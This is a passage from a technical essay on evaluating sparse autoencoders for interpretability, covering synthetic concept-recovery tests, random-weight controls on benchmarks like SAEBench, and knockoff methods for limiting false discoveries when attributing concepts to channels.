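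When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. But only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a BatchTopK latent whose write direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the TopK SAE's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

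In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAEs explained roughly 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its write weights are wrong for most concepts, and attributions for rare concepts need the most checking.

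This experiment tests directions but doesn't test short lists of channels. As with latents matched across seeds, a latent can pass the similarity threshold and still write heavily to a channel that doesn't carry the concept. To test channel lists, the data should include sparse links between concepts and channels. For example, a researcher could assign each concept three write channels and make some channels share a disturbance, so that the correct read and write lists differ. A small output network could then use some of the channels and ignore others that only vary with the concept.

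A method is scored on what fraction of the channels it lists are correct and what fraction of the true channels it finds. If it lists 8 channels for a concept, including 2 of the 3 true ones, these scores are 1/4 and 2/3. Running *Concept-SAE* on such data with and without the loss that pulls write weights towards read weights would show whether that loss helps, and raising the loss coefficient would show when it starts to do harm.

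If a method fails on data that meets its assumptions, there is little reason to trust the channels it lists for a real network. Success is weaker evidence, because real concepts may overlap or depend on one another in ways that the data leaves out. Concept bottleneck models allow a test with real photographs, because training assigns each concept to a known neuron. A method that can't find the "wing colour" neuron in the bottleneck layer has failed a test that should be easy. Leakage complicates the scoring, since other neurons may carry some of the same information.

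### Scores that random weights also reach

For networks whose concepts are unknown, researchers usually rely on general measures of SAE quality, such as those in SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such measures can tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

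- A frozen decoder keeps its random write weights throughout training, so only the reading side learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random read weights and learns only thresholds and write weights.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each write direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Restricted versions | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
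| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing, from SAEBench, measures how well individual latents match labelled concepts, and causal editing measures whether changing latents precisely changes the model's answers. The trained SAEs and the restricted ones score similarly on both.

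The frozen decoder is the most informative case for channel attribution. Its write weights are random, so a list of the eight channels to which a latent writes most would contain no information about the network. The SAE's large number of latents doesn't make a close match to a concept likely either. In Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 channels, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given concept. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the write weights are right.

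The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is far above 0.09 and leaves a lot of room for learning. The decoder's good results are partly evidence that small adjustments are enough, as Korznikov and colleagues interpret them, and partly evidence that the measures are too lenient.

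A complementary control keeps the SAE and randomises the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in a text had activated the latent and which were marked falsely.

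In the largest model, these scores overlapped for the trained and random networks. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed even the word's identity. In small models, however, the trained networks scored higher than the random ones.

The latents themselves still differed between trained and random networks. In trained networks, later layers had more latents that responded to a variety of tokens, while in random networks most latents even there responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input, in which case an SAE that finds a latent for a particular word is describing the network correctly, even though the network never learned to represent that word. They also cite an experiment on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure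 in trained transformers than in random ones.

This control would suit *Concept-SAE* particularly well because its concepts come from labels. A ResNet-18 with random weights still preserves a lot of information about the photograph, so its activations may be enough to train a passable beard detector. If that detector works almost as well as one trained on the trained classifier's activations, its accuracy mostly reflects information in the photographs rather than what the classifier learned. If its channel list is also just as short, the L1 penalty is probably the reason.

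### False discoveries among many candidates

Testing many links can produce many false positives. With 37 concepts and 512 channels, there are 18,944 possible links, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would accept about 950 of them even if none were real. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses the same problem for latents with a statistical method called knockoffs.

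A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. It has the same correlations with the other variables as the original, but it has no connection to the outcome beyond what the originals already explain. Enkhbayar made knockoffs for the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia 70M and fitted a classifier to predict whether a film review was positive from all 1,024 variables. Each latent's statistic $W_j$ is the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its knockoff. For a latent with no real connection, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

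$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This procedure selected 129 latents. The limit of 0.1 applies to the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so the share among these 129 could be higher. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but real latent values are never negative and are mostly zero, so the actual error rate is uncertain. The experiment covers one layer, one task and one random seed.

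Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents examined carry no signal relevant to the task, but a latent may be relevant even if the classifier doesn't select it. The classifier has an L1 penalty, so if two latents carry the same information, it may use one and ignore the other. Enkhbayar also acknowledges that the results show which latents are associated with a label, not whether the network uses them.

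The same procedure could select channels for a concept, with the channels as variables and "beard" as the label. It would limit false discoveries among thousands of candidate links, but it would tend to find channels that help to read the concept, whether or not the concept writes to them. In the earlier example with a shared disturbance, channel 2 improves the prediction of $s$ once channel 1 is known, so the procedure would correctly select both. Channel 2 is still not a write channel, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as a list of write channels.
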